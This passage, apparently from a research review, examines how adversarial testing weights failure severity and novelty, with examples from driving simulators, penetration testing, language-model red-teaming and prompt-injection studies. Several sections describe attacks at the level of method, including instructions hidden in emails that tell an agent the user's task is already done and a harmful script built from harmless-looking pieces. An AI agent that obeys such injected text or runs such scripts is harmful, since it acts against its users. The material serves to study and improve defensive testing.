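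Another approach is to restrict the adversary. *FREA* (2024) estimates the states from which some driving policy could still keep the car safe, and guides the adversary to stay in them. This produced more near misses and far fewer unavoidable collisions. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a search that targets the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions, favouring those that the car could almost have avoided.

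### Repairing the target during the search

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) argues that an adversary trained to maximise a harmfulness score exploits a few easy kinds of attack, and that adding a diversity objective mostly produces variety within those kinds. Its method instead changes the system under test. The adversary attacks a language model for a period, and the researchers then train the model to refuse the attacks that worked. They reset the adversary to its starting point, clear its stored attacks and begin again. An attack that scored highly in one round should score low in the next, so the adversary has to find other kinds. This resembles the test of repairing a bug and replaying the failures.

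The researchers added the method to GFlowNet, a training technique that samples attacks roughly in proportion to their reward. A safety classifier sorted the attacks into 11 hazard categories. The published examples from GFlowNet alone all fell under privacy, and many were versions of a request for someone's home address. With the periodic repairs, the adversary found attacks in six categories. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds, and the repairs added about 6% to the training time.

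The researchers also trained a model to refuse each method's attacks, then attacked it with the other method. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on GFlowNet's attacks. GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on the new method's attacks. The paper describes this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but such a ratio is unstable when one rate is close to zero. On another target, Gemma, the rates were about 26% and 0.65%, a ratio of 40. The 31.28% figure also had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. The new method's attacks succeeded more often on all four targets, which is better evidence than the size of the ratio.

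Repairing the target may not be enough by itself. In Tava's follow-up study, the spread of attacks fell by 50% after 12 adversary updates against a fixed target, but by only 11% against a target retrained after every second update. After 24 updates, the declines were 48% and 45%. Tava did not reset the adversary, and each update to the target was small. Either difference could explain why retraining only delayed the narrowing.

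### Curiosity in penetration testing

Network testers had noticed the same problem earlier. Yang and Liu (2022) write in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* that agents trained to find the single most rewarding attack path behave monotonously. Their agent receives a curiosity bonus based on how badly one neural network predicts the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. A coverage mask also discourages the agent from repeating actions within a run.

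Yang and Liu trained agents to compromise the target in few actions and to gain privileged access to many machines, varying the weights on these two objectives to produce different kinds of intruder. They combined the objectives with Chebyshev scoring, which can find trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. In a simulated network, some of these agents did better on both objectives than the agents trained with weighted sums.

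This gives a tester both quick and thorough intruders, but both kinds may enter through the same flaw. The curiosity bonus helps an agent explore, but it fades as the network becomes familiar, so it does not reward the trained agent for continuing to vary its attacks. The main reward then determines the agent's final route.

### Differences that do not matter

A diversity bonus is itself a proxy measure, so an adversary can exploit it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied adversaries that hide instructions in the emails or documents an AI agent reads. Two earlier methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, discourage repetition by rewarding differences in wording or randomness in word choice. The adversaries could earn these bonuses by rephrasing sentences or inserting unrelated text while still relying on one strategy, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete.

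Repetition also makes the number of successes a poor guide to their value. During training, PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of its attacks and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. But when He and colleagues trained agents to resist the successful attacks, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was less resistant. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. This is one comparison on one model, and the researchers attribute the gap only partly to a lack of variety in PISmith's attacks.

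Measures that ignore trivial changes are harder to exploit. *PIPETTE* breaks attacks into recurring components and gives a bonus when a successful attack contains something that earlier components cannot explain. In driving, Ghazal and colleagues group speeds into bands of 10 miles per hour, so two scenarios that differ only in speed, one at 31 miles per hour and the other at 38, count as the same. But 39 and 41 still count as different, and a single blind spot would count twice if the adversary exploited it from both the left and the right.

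*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) broadens the search at an earlier stage. It first looks for conflicts, which are hazardous interactions that need not be close to a collision, and then alters them until a collision occurs. On Baidu's Apollo driving system, it found up to 12 distinct types of collision in one run, twice as many as the best existing methods. Collision types correspond more closely to causes than raw trajectories do, but one bug can still produce several types.

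A novelty bonus can also reward new failures that hardly matter. If the reward is severity plus novelty, a familiar fatal crash with severity 10 and novelty 0 scores 10, while a harmless scrape with severity 1 and novelty 10 scores 11. Rewarding coverage of more categories can have the same effect. *Active Attacks* includes, among its examples of new kinds of harm, a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier filed under specialised advice.

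The remedy is to reward novelty only when a failure meets a minimum severity. With a minimum of 5, the scrape scores 1, the familiar crash still scores 10, and a new crash with a severity of 6 and a novelty of 8 scores 14. Corso et al. and He et al. already give their bonuses only for failures, so a tester would just have to raise the threshold from any failure to a severe one. The drawback is a sparser bonus, because the adversary gets nothing extra for a new but mild failure that might have led it to a severe one.

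A minimum severity does not filter out the thousand umbrella crashes, because they all meet it. To deal with them, the tester has to group failures by cause before rewarding novelty, or repair the bug and search again. In the flight-management study, rejecting plans with duplicate waypoints and repeating the search would have shown how easily the adversary could find failures with another cause.

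## Whether severity weighting finds more critical failures

Adding severity to a reward takes effort and can distort the search, so a tester needs evidence that it helps find more critical failures, meaning failures that are severe, plausible in use and avoidable. There is little such evidence, since none of the studies below meets every requirement of a fair test and only two ran the same search with and without a severity term.

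### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of severity weighting, the tester should run the same search twice with the same budget, changing only the severity term. The flight-management study compared its adaptive search with methods that differed from it in more than their reward, so it did not isolate that effect.

Results should cover several search budgets, since the best method can change as a search goes on. Chen and colleagues compared methods for testing driving systems over 1,600 search steps. A rival method, MOSAT, found new types of collision fastest at first, but it then levelled off and their own method overtook it.

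The tester should also score severity with a measure that the search did not optimise. If a search rewards closing speed and closing speed rises, the optimiser works, but the crashes may not be more harmful. Moss and colleagues discuss another measure in their 2021 report on driving risk, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash, which depends on the weights of both vehicles. Suppose a car and another vehicle close at 20 metres per second and lock together. If they weigh the same, the car's velocity changes by 10 metres per second. If the other vehicle is a lorry 19 times as heavy, it changes by 19. The closing speed is the same in both crashes, but the people in the car are much worse off in the crash with the lorry.

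Xiao and colleagues' braking grade is separate in this sense, because their adversary's reward did not include it. However, it measures how hard a crash was to avoid, not how much harm the crash did.

Mean severity can mislead even with a good measure of severity. Suppose a search without a severity term finds 40 mild failures and 10 severe ones, and a search with the term finds only the same 10 severe ones. The term raises mean severity without revealing any new failures. The severity of the worst failure is also a poor metric because a search that finds more failures will usually find a higher maximum, as in the flight-management study. The number of distinct failures above a fixed severity is a better metric.

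Counting every violation can overstate the number of distinct failures, because many violations may share a cause. *BehAVExplor* (2023), a study of the Apollo driving system, sorted rule violations by cause, such as failing to predict the movement of slow vehicles. In one scenario, random testing produced an average of 37.8 violations per run, of which only 6.2 were distinct.

*Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) instead compares the settings of each test. Its method, AutoFuzz, treats two violations as distinct if a chosen share of their settings differ by a chosen margin. AutoFuzz found 169 distinct violations in 300 simulations when half the settings had to differ by at least 10% of their range, and 35 when the margin was 20%.

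Violations with very different settings can share a cause. The AutoFuzz researchers retrained a camera-based driving program on some of the scenarios it had failed, using another controller's successful drives as examples. In each of four traffic situations, the retrained program then passed between 75 and 100 of 100 other scenarios it had failed before. This suggests that many of the supposedly distinct violations came from the same few weaknesses.

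In their driving report, Moss and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling, which shows how much the search itself contributes. Tree search had a higher failure rate in all six scenarios, for example 34.1% against 0.5% at an intersection. But random sampling reached its first failure slightly sooner at the pedestrian crosswalk, and its most likely failure in the head-on turn was at least as likely as tree search's. The comparison did not include closing speeds, so it is unclear whether tree search found worse crashes.

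Finally, the tester should check that the severe failures are plausible and avoidable.

### Driving tests that reward impact speed

*CCFM* comes closest to this standard among the driving tests. Its severity term specifies a minimum closing speed, and the researchers ran the generator with and without that term, keeping everything else in the generator the same.

| Constraints on the collision | Collision rate | Mean relative speed at impact |
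|---|---|---|
| Contact point | 51.6% | 2.3 m/s |
| Contact point and heading | 48.4% | 2.6 m/s |
| Contact point, heading and severity | 46.4% | 2.8 m/s |

The severity term raised the mean speed by 0.2 metres per second. The heading constraint, which controls the angle of the crash, had already raised it by 0.3.

Losing some slow collisions could explain much of the 0.2 increase in mean collision speed. The collision rate fell by 2 percentage points when the researchers added the severity term. If the lost collisions had all been at almost zero speed, the mean of the rest would have risen from 2.6 to about 2.7 without any additional fast crashes. Because the published figures are rounded, this could account for the whole increase.

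Chance is another possible explanation. Relative speed had a standard deviation of 4.9 metres per second with all three constraints. If the collisions in the two settings were independent, each setting would need nearly 5,000 collisions for a difference of 0.2 to be twice its standard error. Pairing the results scene by scene would reduce that number, but the published comparison gives no measure of uncertainty.

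The choice of collision type had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked only for cut-ins, in which a vehicle moves sharply into the car's lane, the mean speed was 4.4 metres per second and the collision rate was 40.0%. Few of the resulting crashes were cut-ins, since only 4.6% of events matched the requested type.

The severity result therefore shows only a slightly higher score on the quantity the generator was designed to raise, not that the crashes were worse in any other respect. The researchers also did not separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. Some were probably avoidable, because the collision rate fell to 36.1% when a more capable planner drove the car.

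AutoFuzz also rewards speed. Its objective for collisions is a weighted sum of the car's speed at impact, its smallest distance to other objects and how close those objects are to the centre of the camera's view. AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best rival method in four traffic situations. But the researchers gave every method the same objective, so the gain comes from the way AutoFuzz searches, and the effect of the speed term is unknown.

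AutoFuzz also argues against focusing too heavily on severity, because methods that breed new tests from the most extreme violations tend to miss slower collisions, which can still help engineers improve the car. This concern is fair when slow and fast collisions have different causes. If they share a cause, the slow collision is useful mainly because it may be easier to find.

*Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) rewards an adversary for driving fast in the opposite direction to the car under test, because a high-speed head-on crash can do the most damage. The adversary earns this reward whether or not it hits anything. When the researchers removed three other terms from the reward, the adversary learned to drive in circles at top speed and block the road. A tester who wants fast impacts should reward speed only at the moment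 of a collision.

### Spending a test budget on high-impact tasks

The clearest comparison with and without severity weighting uses language-model agents. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied how to divide a limited number of test runs among tasks with different consequences. They used 70 airline customer-service scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to search, book and change flights. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The researchers collected 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. A trial failed if the agent's actions and the final state of the system did not match a reference solution.

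Each scenario had a fixed impact score:

- 5 if the task called for an irreversible action
- 4 if it changed a record and involved a payment or a confirmation
- 3 if it changed a record without either
- 1 if it only looked up information

The researchers compared six rules for choosing the next scenario to run:

- **Uniform** goes through the scenarios in a fixed order and starts again at the end.
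- **Random** picks any scenario with trials left.
- **Failure-rate** picks the scenario with the highest observed failure rate, except for one choice in ten, which is random. It treats an untested scenario as if it always failed.
- **Risk-aware** works the same way but ranks scenarios by failure rate times impact.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate, draws one value from each distribution, multiplies it by the impact score and picks the highest result. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another chance.
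- **Contextual sampling** adds a prediction from the scenario's features, such as whether it involves several flights.

In plain Thompson sampling, the failure rate of a scenario with f failures and s passes has the distribution Beta(1 + f, 1 + s), so an untested scenario has a mean failure rate of 0.5. Contextual sampling adds two imaginary trials, split according to the failure rate predicted from the scenario's features. If the predicted rate is 0.8, it adds 1.6 failures and 0.4 passes, which raises an untested scenario's mean to 2.6 / 4, or 0.65.

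The researchers used each rule to select from recorded trials rather than running the agent again, and repeated this 30 times with the trials in a different order. They judged the rules by the total impact of the failures found. The table gives the results for 50 trials. The published results don't include the number of failures or their mean impact, but both can be calculated from the cost figures. The number of failures is failures per dollar multiplied by dollars spent, and the mean impact is impact per dollar divided by failures per dollar.

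| Rule | Total impact | Failures found | Mean impact per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 62.2 | 22 | 2.9 |
| Random | 59.9 | 21 | 2.9 |
| Failure-rate | 166.2 | 42 | 4.0 |
| Risk-aware | 205.3 | 42 | 4.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 204.5 | 41 | 4.9 |
| Contextual sampling | 215.4 | 44 | 4.9 |

The failure-rate and risk-aware rules differ only in the impact score. Each found about 42 failures, so the difference in total impact comes from which scenarios failed. The failures found with severity weighting were worse by this score.

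This result holds even if a 5 is not exactly five times as bad as a 1. With a mean impact of 4.0, at most 75% of the failure-rate rule's failures can have scored 5, a share reached only if all the others scored 1. With a mean of 4.9, at least about 90% of the risk-aware rule's failures must have scored 5. The risk-aware rule therefore found at least 38 failures in the top category on average, and the failure-rate rule found at most 31.

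However, most of the improvement over uniform testing did not require the impact score. The risk-aware rule gained 143 points over the uniform rule, and the failure-rate rule gained 104. The failure-rate rule also had a higher mean impact than the uniform rule, which suggests that the scenarios with the highest failure rates tended to have high impact scores. In a collection where the most serious tasks seldom failed, the failure-rate rule could direct testing away from them, and an impact score might matter more.

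The main weakness is that the same impact score guided the search and defined success. A rule that prioritizes scenarios with a score of 5 will naturally do well on a total that counts those scenarios five times. As an independent check, people could have read the failed conversations and rated the harm without seeing the impact scores.

Such a check might give different answers, because the score describes the task, not what the agent did. If a customer is entitled to cancel a booking and the agent refuses, the failure earns 5 points, although the agent did nothing irreversible. If an agent wrongly cancels a booking during what should have been a simple enquiry, the failure earns 1 point. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that their score cannot be used to rate a new failure from what happened in the conversation, and that a poor score could steer tests away from tasks with serious consequences.

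The study also does not include the hardest part of adversarial testing. The 70 scenarios and their scores existed before the search began, whereas an adversary in a driving simulator has to discover which disturbances lead to severe crashes. Failures were also common enough, with the uniform rule finding 22 in 50 trials, that the search never went long without one to which an impact score could be applied.

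The 42 failures may also include repeats. Every scenario had at least six trials, so nine scenarios are enough to use up a budget of 50. The published totals do not show how many different scenarios or causes produced the failures, and Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more diverse or more severe ones.

The risk-aware rule scored 24% higher than the failure-rate rule with 50 trials, 7% higher with 100 and 17% higher with 300. With 700 trials, both rules scored 1,056.2 because they had found almost every failure in the collection. Severity weighting changes the order in which a tester finds a fixed set of failures, so it helps only when the tester has to stop early. This is common, for example when a developer retests an agent after each change to its instructions.

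Contextual sampling had the highest total at 50 trials, 10 points ahead of the risk-aware rule. It was not significantly better at 100, 150 or 200 trials, but it was 76 points ahead at 300. Plain Thompson sampling did equally well at 300, so the gain came from more sensible exploration, not from the scenario features. The significance tests cover only the order of the recorded trials, so they do not show that the ranking would hold for other agents or tasks.

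### Severe failures found through wider coverage

A search may find severe failures without a severity weight if it covers enough different conditions. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, tested systems that are expensive to run by first trying many scenarios on a cheaper substitute, such as a simulator. A model predicts how badly each scenario would go on the real system by correcting the substitute's results with the real tests done so far. The method then keeps scenarios that are in unexplored regions and have a predicted severity above a threshold, sorts them into clusters and tests one from each. It doesn't favor scenarios far above the threshold over those just above it.

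One experiment used a real four-legged robot that had to move at a commanded velocity. The robot failed a test if its average velocity error was above 0.7. Each method used 10 random tests and 20 that it selected. For each of three error levels, the table compares the share of tests above that level with the share for BAMS, an earlier method that also uses a substitute that is easier to run.

| Minimum error | Parashar and colleagues | BAMS |
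|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The two methods found similar numbers of failures, but only the coverage-based method found any in the most severe group. BAMS kept testing near failures it had found early. This evidence is weak because there were few tests and only two repetitions, and because the two methods also differ in how they predict failures.

The failures were not very dangerous. The robot was inside a square of cardboard boxes, and fast commands brought it close to a box, where its obstacle avoidance took over and stopped it. A stopped robot's error equals the speed it was told to move at, so the most "severe" failures were probably those with the fastest commands. Stopping before a box is arguably what the robot should do, so a higher severity score did not mean a worse outcome here.

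The same method found more failures than random sampling in the nuPlan driving benchmark, where the severity measure was time to collision. About 32% of its tests had a time to collision below 0.3 seconds and 29% reached zero, compared with between 21% and 23% for random sampling at the thresholds the researchers tried. These results don't show that the crashes were worse, because every collision has a time to collision of zero.

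An experiment on recognising vehicles in camera images is more informative because the researchers removed parts of their method one at a time. The table shows failures and severe failures as shares of all tests. A test counts as a failure if its failure score is at least 0.5, and as a severe failure if the score is at least 0.7.

| Version | Failures | Severe failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
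| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| No preference for unexplored regions | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| No such preference and no clustering | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Preference for unexplored regions only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

Removing both sources of variety produced more failures but fewer severe ones. A tester who looked only at the number of failures would have chosen the version with the narrowest coverage. However, the difference between 3% and 1% is small, the researchers give no uncertainty for it, and it is based on the same failure score that guided the search.

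Parashar and colleagues describe coverage as the average distance between pairs of failures, but their formula adds up the distances between all pairs and divides by the number of failures, not the number of pairs. Two failures at a distance of 1 would have a coverage of 1, and duplicating each failure would raise it to 2. If the software follows the formula, finding more failures raises coverage even when they are duplicates. That could not explain the results in the table, where the versions with more failures had lower coverage, but it could exaggerate the difference in coverage where one method both found more failures and had higher coverage.

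### More frequent harm without worse harm

Stronger attacks can make average severity look worse without making any single failure more severe. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and edit files on a user's computer, with 11 language models. One set of 786 attacks used standard ways of slipping malicious instructions to a language model. Another set of 726 exploited the agent's abilities, for instance by having it write a harmful script one harmless-looking piece at a time and then run it. The researchers ran each attack three times, and a judge model rated the safety of the agent's behaviour from 1 (severe consequences) to 5 (fully safe).

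| | Standard attacks | Agent-specific attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in at least one of three runs | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| Succeeded in all three runs | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| Mean safety score | 4.23 | 3.66 |

The average safety score was lower for the agent-specific attacks because more of them succeeded. When Ma and colleagues grouped attacks by how many of the three runs succeeded, the safety scores within each group were nearly the same for both sets. They write that the new attacks "broaden exposure rather than deepen per-case harm".

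To see how this happens, suppose that in both sets, attacks that succeed at least once average a safety score of 2.4 and all others average 4.8. With success rates of 22.9% and 47.4%, the overall averages would be 4.25 and 3.66, almost exactly the published figures.

This study therefore shows an increase in the number of failures, but not in their severity. The increase still matters because if successes double and the harm per success stays the same, severe harms also roughly double. But the researchers did not reward severity when they created the attacks, so their results cannot show what a severity weight would add.

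Their severity measure is more credible than most. One person labelled 200 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the person's safety score was within one point of the judge's in 98% of them. But the same judge model also decided whether an attack had succeeded, so a mistake about what the agent had done could affect both the safety score and the success verdict.

### How weights decide which system looks riskier

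Severity weights also matter after a search, when a tester uses the failures to compare systems. In their driving report, Moss and colleagues tested three driving policies in six scenarios and measured severity by closing speed at impact. The experiment shows how much a combined risk score depends on its weights, but it cannot show whether rewarding severity finds worse crashes, because their search did not reward it.

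The two most different policies were the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which follows simple traffic rules, and a model predictive controller (MPC), which plans a short distance ahead. The researchers deliberately left the MPC untuned and did not limit its acceleration, which may be why its crashes were faster.

| | IDM | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the search | 87.7% | 33.1% |
| Mean cost of a failure | 1.05 | 2.46 |
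| Risk score with failure measures weighted by 10 | 74.3 | 39.0 |
| Risk score with equal weights | 13.2 | 22.9 |

The risk score combines four measures of cost (the mean, the worst case and two tail measures) with three measures of failure (the failure rate, how soon the first failure appeared and the highest likelihood of any failure). IDM looks nearly twice as risky as MPC when the failure measures count ten times as much as the cost measures, but MPC looks much riskier when the weights are equal.

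Moss and colleagues describe the score as an area on a circular chart, but the published values are close to a plain weighted sum. For IDM in the highway-merging scenario, the weighted measures add up to 21.7, and the published score is 21.65. If the overall scores are also sums, the two published scores for each policy are enough to separate cost from failure. With a weight of w on the failure measures, the scores are roughly:

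- IDM: 6.4 + 6.8w
- MPC: 21.1 + 1.8w

MPC looks riskier than IDM at weights below about 2.9 and less risky above that. The right weight can't be determined from the test results.

The highest likelihood contributes a surprisingly large share of IDM's score, around 4.9 of the 6.8, compared with about 0.9 from the failure rate and 1.0 from the speed of the first failure. This likelihood is a probability density, and almost all of its contribution seems to come from the highway-stopping scenario, where densities were high because the simulated errors in velocity had by far the narrowest spread. Without the likelihood measure, a weight of 10 would give IDM about 25 and MPC about 34, so MPC would still look riskier. The reversal therefore depends on a number that would change if the researchers measured velocity in different units.

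Multiplying the failure rate by the mean cost avoids choosing a weight, but the result depends on how the tester averages. With the overall figures, the product is 0.92 for IDM and 0.81 for MPC. Multiplying within each scenario and then averaging gives 0.91 for IDM and 0.97 for MPC, which reverses the order. Neither product is an expected cost on real roads, because the failure rates come from a search for failures.

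The results for single scenarios are easier to interpret. IDM failed more often than MPC in all six, but its failures had a lower mean cost in five, so comparing the two in those five requires a judgement about how much severity matters. In the sixth, the left turn, MPC did better on both measures, so it did better however they are weighted. MPC failed in 5.7% of runs at a mean cost of 1.25, while IDM failed in 99.7% at a mean cost of 1.85.
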